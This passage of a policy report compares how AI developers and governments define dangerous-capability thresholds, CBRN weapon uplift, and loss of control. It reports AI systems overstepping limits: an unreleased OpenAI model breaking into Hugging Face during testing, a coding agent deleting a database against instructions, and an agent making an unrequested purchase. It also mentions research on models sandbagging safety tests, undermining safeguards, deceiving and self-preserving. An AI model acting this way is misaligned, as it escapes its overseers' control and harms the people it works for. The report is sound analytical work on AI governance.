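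Even OpenAI's figures are only half of a risk threshold, because they give a severity without a probability. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but a yearly chance of one in a thousand or one in a million could satisfy that promise, depending on who is judging.

### Categories that OpenAI dropped and downgraded

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be on the scale defined above. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not have achieved it with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also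 be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Under these criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a new group of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds that would block a release. It split the former model autonomy category into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a tracked danger, while long-range autonomous action and self-replication became research categories. Two further research categories cover models that deliberately underperform in safety tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its decisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

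OpenAI argued that AI persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle the problem through misuse investigations and its ban on political manipulation. The company also said that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

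The headline of Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), highlighted the removal of persuasion from the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. He warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

The critics have a fair point about the criteria. A danger can fail the measurability test because it is hard to study, but that doesn't mean it is small. OpenAI's physical argument about nuclear weapons is better, since a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable counts against slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections, however large it becomes.

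OpenAI later brought persuasion back in a weaker form. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers for this danger, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework does have thresholds for manipulation, so a persuasive model could cross a threshold there that has no equivalent at OpenAI.

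### How Anthropic's policy became less specific

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than OpenAI has and publishes a reason for most of the changes. The first version, from September 2023, included a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards, because it had decided that those abilities were less dangerous than it had assumed. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

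The same revision replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model is well short of each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The revision also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security measures had to withstand. The company reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one.

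Each of these changes has a sensible justification. Together they replaced several things an outsider could check, such as a named test or a three-month deadline, with judgments by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. According to METR, the May 2025 version covered cyber operations along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July 2026 version has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and none for cyberattacks. Anthropic had acted without a cyber threshold in April 2026, when it restricted its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software flaws, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from its thresholds. The model used in the attack on the water utility would cross no threshold in Anthropic's table, but it would probably count as "High" at OpenAI, whose lower cyber threshold includes automated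 discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

### What happens when a model crosses a line

At OpenAI, a model that reaches a High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

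This rule was tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its earlier models had reached only the High threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described the two events as signs of growing risk and announced stronger safeguards.

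*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made a new monitoring system compulsory for training its most capable models, which requires roughly 20% more computing. No such monitoring had been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Any safeguard that depends on a capability threshold has this weakness, since a company that underrates its model will not switch the safeguard on.

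The company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September, two weeks after the company announced the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

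The threshold clearly had some effect, since OpenAI disclosed an uncomfortable finding about its own product and gave up training time during a close race. But it is hard to say whether the company did everything it had promised, because the 2025 framework does not specify how much work has to stop for development to count as halted, or what safeguards would be good enough to resume it. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made a similar complaint about the requirements for High models, calling that standard "super vague" and finding it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

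Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with two lists. For each capability threshold, one list sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other sets out what every leading developer should do, which is usually to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic hopes to follow the recommendations on the second list but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

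In exchange, the company must publish more about its reasoning. Every three to six months, it must report on the risks of its models and explain why the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any decision to go ahead. An outside reviewer must examine any report on a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold if the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board, can also demand an outside review.

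That makes the automated-research threshold unusually important, but it has been hard to write. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when the company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Anthropic's experts needed several attempts to agree on what it meant, a rival applying the same text would have little chance of reaching the same answer.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the nonprofit SaferAI rated twelve frameworks, found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could make or veto the decision. xAI's framework, as excerpted by METR, is similarly noncommittal, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

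### What a company may do if a rival is less careful

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, which could make the world more dangerous. The argument depends on the pause having little influence on anyone else. If a pause by a leading company persuaded governments to act or competitors to follow, it could reduce the risk even though the company fell behind.

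A year earlier, OpenAI adopted a clause on marginal risk under which it may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

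The conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 80. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 85 and still be more protective than the rival. Successful attempts through its model would rise from 1 in 100 to 15 in 100. OpenAI might answer that anyone it turned away could go to the rival, so the total risk would hardly change. That argument is persuasive if the rival's model is open-weight and easy to run, but much less so if the rival serves only one country or bans suspicious users. OpenAI itself would judge which situation applied.

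If every developer had such a clause, they could all move towards the standard of the least careful company, though none could use the clause to become the least careful itself. SaferAI raises this worry in general terms, saying that several of the companies it studied measured risk against their competitors, which "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's only when it uses the marginal-risk clause. A comparison with competitors could therefore influence a decision without any announcement.

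Anthropic's commitments are built around three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
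- Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument for their own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its work if it has to.
- A competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

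None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, which is the most likely situation in a close race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. If it went ahead, and comparison with rivals was a major reason, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the decision. Anthropic would also have to publish its analysis of the competition, and it promises to acknowledge a significant risk from its own models even when they add little to the total risk. This is a better check than OpenAI's clause because the executives who want to release the model cannot approve the decision on their own.

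Meta may not need a special clause. According to METR's excerpt, Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading, a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a competitor releases one that is just as helpful. Alder, the invented model that helped beginners no more than a competitor's open-weight model did, might therefore never reach Meta's highest threshold.

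These provisions could make a company's safeguards depend on what developers in a rival country do, even if the companies have no agreement with each other. If a Chinese developer released a dangerous open-weight model, an American company could lower the safeguards it requires of itself, or the reverse could happen, without either government making a decision. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

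### What comparisons of the frameworks found

METR's review is the broadest description of what companies have promised. It covers twelve published policies and records which of nine elements each contains. All twelve included measures to prevent misuse after release, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Nine policies had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to testing a model's full capabilities.

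METR's list of dangers suggests where agreement would be easiest. Eleven of the twelve policies mention biological weapons in some form (Cohere's is the exception), at least ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's include manipulation. But two companies that both list biological weapons may still disagree about how much help with making them is too much. METR also has a stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

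SaferAI's researchers tried to measure the quality of 12 AI company frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They produced 780 scores, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

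Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it will accept. This was among the worst results, and it concerns the question that matters most for a shared definition. SaferAI wanted to see the tolerance stated as a probability and a severity, but many companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

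The scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management scheme that one of its own researchers helped write. It also scored written commitments, so a company could gain marks for a promise it did not keep or lose them for a good practice it did not write down. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

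### Red and yellow lines in China

None of the twelve companies on METR's list was Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were absent, and so was Z.ai, which had promised at Seoul, when it was called Zhipu, to publish a framework by February 2025.

The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework uses "red lines" for thresholds that would make a risk intolerable and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a model is approaching one. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

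The laboratory's accompanying technical report describes tests of recent models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory judged that none of the models had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow lines.

This structure is close to OpenAI's, with one level that calls for safeguards and a higher one that stops work. The two documents also cover mostly the same dangers, and American and Chinese experts could probably compare them line by line. But Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba follow its framework, so an American company that adopted matching thresholds would still not know what its Chinese competitors had agreed to do.

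## How much help with a mass-casualty weapon is too much?

Companies and lawmakers mostly agree that a model is dangerous if it would give someone a lot of help in making a weapon that could kill many people, but they disagree on how much help that is. Their thresholds differ on who receives the help, how much of the work the model assists with, and what the person could have done without it. Experiments have not settled the question, because AI has improved people's answers on a screen much more than their work in a laboratory. Some developers therefore add safeguards to their strongest models before knowing whether those models have crossed the threshold.

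### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the main thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's wording is from its July 2026 policy, and the other companies' wording is from METR's December 2025 review. Some companies have further levels for more advanced help.

| Source | Who receives the help | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
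| OpenAI, "High" level | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helping them make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" from a CBRN attack | A world without generative AI |
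| Microsoft, "High" level | Someone with a science education, or a PhD-level expert | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known CBRN weapon (for the first) or a novel one (for the expert) | Not stated |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Help in developing a biological weapon, such as detailed advice | Not stated |
| California, New York and Illinois | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, with more than 50 casualties | Sources other than foundation models |
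| EU Code of Practice | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides |
| China's national framework | Extremists and terrorists | Knowledge and abilities for nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | What existing controls allow |

The EU Code lets each company set its own thresholds. The passage METR quotes requires measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory also applies its yellow and red lines to biological and chemical dangers.

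Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one in the table based on expected harm, which is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Its advantage is that it accounts for how many people might try. But it doesn't put a number on "severe scale", so a rival would have to guess how much expected harm is too much.

### What the wording leaves open

None of the companies in the table says how large an improvement must be to count as "significant" or "meaningful". Raman and colleagues recommended that developers separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with suitable base cases, and leave a margin of safety for poor estimates. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, turned this idea into a test in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language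 Models*. They had experts score attack plans that people wrote with and without a model. The model's help counted as "material" if it raised a score by at least a tenth of the scoring scale and the rise was too large to be explained by chance. This had to be true both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who improved an existing one. The one-tenth threshold is fairly arbitrary, but another laboratory could apply the same rule and get a definite answer.

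The thresholds also use similar words for people with different levels of training. OpenAI would class someone who has just finished a biology degree as a "novice," while Microsoft would class them as a medium-skilled actor. Amazon's study would have excluded the same graduate from its biology group, which admitted people who had taken at least one college course in the subject but had not completed a degree in it.

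People with different training gain different things from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. A company that tests only beginners could therefore miss a model that is dangerous when a graduate student uses it. Birch, the invented genetic model that helps an experienced virologist but not a beginner, would pass any test that used only beginners.

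Whether the weapon is known or novel also matters. For a known weapon, much of the information already exists, and the main obstacle is usually the skill to use it. A novel weapon also requires original research, which few people can do. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without a person.

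A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to design and deploy a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Microsoft's top level covers help for both an expert working on a highly dangerous new weapon and a low-skilled person making a known one. Two companies could therefore both report that a model was below their highest level and mean quite different things.

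Finally, the thresholds differ in how many of the steps toward an attack the model has to help with. OpenAI's High level concerns creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds for known weapons also mention deploying or delivering them. California counts help with either creation or release. A model that helped only with production could therefore cross OpenAI's line but not Anthropic's.

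Small gains at each stage can also add up. Suppose an attack has four stages, all of which must succeed, and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, or about a 6% chance of completing the whole attack. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to 13%. A test of any one stage would show a modest improvement, even though the chance of completing the attack had roughly doubled. But if one stage depends on hands-on skill that the model cannot teach, and the attacker has a one in 100 chance of getting through it, the overall chance can't exceed 1%, no matter how much the model helps with the other three.

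### Better than a search engine, another model or an expert?

The thresholds measure uplift against different baselines. Uplift over a search engine measures everything AI has added to what people could look up themselves. Uplift over existing models measures only what a new release adds. A comparison with a human expert tests whether a model can replace help that is hard to find.

Suppose 1,000 people with a little scientific training each try to plan an attack. With only a search engine, 10 of them would produce a workable plan, compared with 200 if an expert advised them. A developer then releases five models, each somewhat better than the last.

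| Help available | Workable plans per 1,000 people | Compared with a search engine | Compared with the previous model | Compared with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 14 | 1.4 times | No previous model | 7% |
| Second model | 20 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 10% |
| Third model | 28 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 14% |
| Fourth model | 39 | 3.9 times | 1.4 times | 20% |
| Fifth model | 55 | 5.5 times | 1.4 times | 28% |

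A rule against doubling the number of workable plans would stop the second model if the baseline were a search engine. If the baseline for each model were the previous one, the rule would allow all five, even though the number of successful planners rose from 10 to 55. A rule against models as helpful as an expert would also allow all five.

OpenAI avoids this drift by fixing its baseline at the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. But every good model may eventually exceed a fixed baseline. A company could then have to restrict a model even though attackers can already get the same help from a competitor.

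Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an example of the other approach. In a 20-person trial before Beam's release, the company compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This is a sensible way to estimate what Beam's release would change. However, it cannot show whether Kimi K3 was already too helpful, and if the next developer compares its model with Beam, the baseline will have moved again. A rule that addressed both problems would need two figures for each model, one comparing it with what was available on a fixed date and one comparing it with what is available now.

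### What the experiments found

The cheapest way to test for dangerous abilities is to ask a model questions written by experts. Developers can repeat these question sets for every release, but the scores measure only what the model knows. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

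Researchers test what people can do with a model by running controlled trials in which some participants have AI and others have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 57 novices and eight sets of on-screen biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored even higher alone, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

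The effect was much weaker in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models had no safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

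The trial did find some signs of a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though the differences could have been chance, and on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The range is this wide because so few people finished the core tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable ones available now.

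Amazon's study was the largest of these trials and covered all four types of weapon. Its 527 participants wrote attack plans, some using a pre-release model and others using ordinary internet search, and experts scored the plans without knowing which were which. The model gave material help only with radiological weapons. Yet experts rated its instruction as expert-level or better in some cases for every type of weapon, from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical ones. A rule against "expert-level assistance", the phrase in the state laws, might therefore have caught this model in all four areas, while Amazon's rule caught it in one.

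Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main policy sets a threshold for radiological weapons. The scale of the harm may be part of the reason, since the radiological scenario in Amazon's study involved an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, far fewer than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires.

The third method is red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the results. Anthropic used it in September 2026 to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, mostly testing a version without safeguards. Experts rated the uplift from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Ratings that differ this much for the same model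 on the same scale could not support an operational threshold.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise on a defensive problem. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design protection against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease experts scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the other teams' work, and the best team without such an expert beat one of them on every measure. The sample was very small, but the exercise suggests that a model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge before it can replace a world-leading specialist.

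Larger trials would give better estimates of uplift, but they would not show how much is too much. Even if Hong and colleagues had established that AI raised success rates by exactly 1.4 times, a company would still have to decide whether that was "significant". That depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which a laboratory trial cannot measure.

The word "significant" also causes confusion. In statistics it means a result would be unlikely to occur by chance, and in the company thresholds it means the help is large. A small trial can easily miss a large effect, so a finding that uplift was "not statistically significant", like the one from Reflection's trial, is weak evidence about whether a model is safe.

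Researchers also cannot test every step toward an attack. Participants in Amazon's and Reflection's studies only wrote plans, since asking them to carry the plans out would be unethical, so experts had to estimate whether the plans would work. The evidence is still too limited to support a common biological threshold.

### Adding safeguards without proof

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by assuming the worst at its lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. In its Mythos 5.1 assessment, the company said it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had crossed that threshold, so it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they had. For such models, it filters conversations as they happen, limits who can get an exemption, rewards people who find ways round the safeguards, and protects the models against theft. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with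 novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025.

The upper threshold has been harder to apply. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the upper threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By June 2026, the test was whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had revised its wording on novel weapons only the month before, to "better track the threat model of concern".

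Anthropic restricted access to the more advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it judged both models to be below the upper threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt, because too much caution means some legitimate researchers lose time or access, while too little could lead to a great many deaths. A drawback is that the company has less reason to find out where the threshold is. Anthropic acknowledges that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

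Amazon instead acted after a test found that its model provided material uplift for radiological weapons. It trained the model not to give that kind of help and updated its content filters. When it repeated the test before wider release, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. OpenAI's response to Astra's possible Critical cyber capabilities was closer to Anthropic's.

These companies all added protection before they had proof that anyone could carry out an attack, which is a useful point of agreement. They do not yet share a practice, though, because they would act on different evidence. Amazon's biology result was below its limit for material uplift, but Anthropic might treat a model with the same result as above its own limit if it could not rule out the danger. Reflection's trial tested only whether Beam was more helpful than an existing model.

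The safeguards also depend on how a company releases its model. Filters can work when users have to go through the company's service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so its developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge or hold the model back. Even on company services, safeguards have not always worked. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

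Anthropic has promised to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, lists this among the commitments that Anthropic kept in its 2026 policy rewrite, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic did not apply those protections everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. A rival relying on the company's public promise would probably not have known about the gap while it lasted.

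## What counts as losing control of an AI system?

The main disagreement about loss of control is whether a brief, recoverable lapse counts. The leading international definition covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The EU's definition covers any loss of the ability to direct a model reliably, which could include mistakes that AI products already make. China has no established definition, and its main framework on AI risk uses the same word for a system that escapes human control and for weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, that counted as loss of control under only some of these definitions.

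### Brief and lasting losses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation where nobody controls one or more AI systems and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The experts exclude present-day cases of unintended model behavior, such as an early chatbot that threatened a user. For control to be lost in their sense, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

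The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues pointed out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) that this left open whether cases where recovery is difficult but possible counted as loss of control. The new wording includes such cases if recovery is "extremely costly", but gives no figure for that threshold. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases an emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", so a vague boundary between them could matter a great deal in a crisis.

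The definition in the EU's Code of Practice, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces in full, is much broader. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. It sets no minimum duration or damage. Because of the word "or", a developer that can no longer reliably direct its model has lost control under this definition, even if it can switch the model off in seconds.

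Read literally, the EU definition covers some fairly ordinary failures. Stix and her colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research give two examples. A coding system deleted a company's database despite instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and her colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This reading is legally sensible, but a foreign negotiator who saw the definition without the rest of the Code could easily miss the market-impact requirement.

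The broad usage has some precedent in other industries. In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flight path, even if the pilot then recovers. A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a still broader definition, which lists seven kinds of behaviour. One is when a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which might include a customer service chatbot helping someone with their homework.

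### Grades of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to make these definitions more useful by dividing events into grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic cost of only 12. From these they derived three categories. A "Deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. The researchers concluded that a Deviation should not count as loss of control.

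Stix and colleagues draw the line between a Deviation and a Bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They adjusted for inflation a threshold from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million.

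The choice between those thresholds could change how officials classify a serious event. Suppose the model in the water utility example had attacked on its own initiative, killing 30 people and causing $700 million in losses. Under the $1.4 billion threshold, this would be a Deviation, which the researchers describe as "some harm or inconvenience". Under the infrastructure threshold, even adjusted for inflation, it would be a Bounded loss of control.

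The scheme also has trouble classifying events that last a long time but do little damage. The researchers meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same cost estimate for both. A program that copied itself onto thousands of servers and resisted removal for years, while doing little harm, would be too hard to contain to count as a Deviation but not damaging enough to count as a Bounded loss. Governments would probably want to know about such a program before it did serious damage.

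The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). Its definition of loss of control depends on whether the operator is "no longer able" to prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. Grades like these could help rivals agree on how serious a small incident was, even if they disagree about whether to call it a loss of control.

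### Misaligned models and uncontrolled ones

California's SB 53 treats a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one route to catastrophe, but does not define "evading". In ordinary English, a prisoner who wanders through a door that a guard left open might not be evading control in the way that one who picks a lock is. Whether a model has evaded control therefore seems to depend partly on what it was trying to do, as well as where it ended up. Including the user widens the phrase, since an agent could ignore its user while its developer could still stop it.

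Companies tend to write about misalignment instead. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI spokesperson described the company's efforts to address "misaligned model activity", including a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Misalignment and loss of control are different problems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that strong enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control. They define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and they say a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable. Stix and colleagues are less confident of this, because they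 think a simple malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. A government that relied on a company's misalignment tests would therefore learn how often a model disobeys without learning whether anyone could stop it.

A definition that depends on a model's aims is also hard to test. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and replication. They judged the overall evidence for the danger "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards a risk but had serious limitations. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. They warn that responsible experiments may never be able to show this for the most dangerous properties.

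Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that leading models were starting to demonstrate it reliably. They differed partly in their standards, since Uuk's group worried that a model might pass a test of situational awareness by repeating memorised facts about itself. The group's review also covered only models released up to mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026.

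### What *shikong* covers

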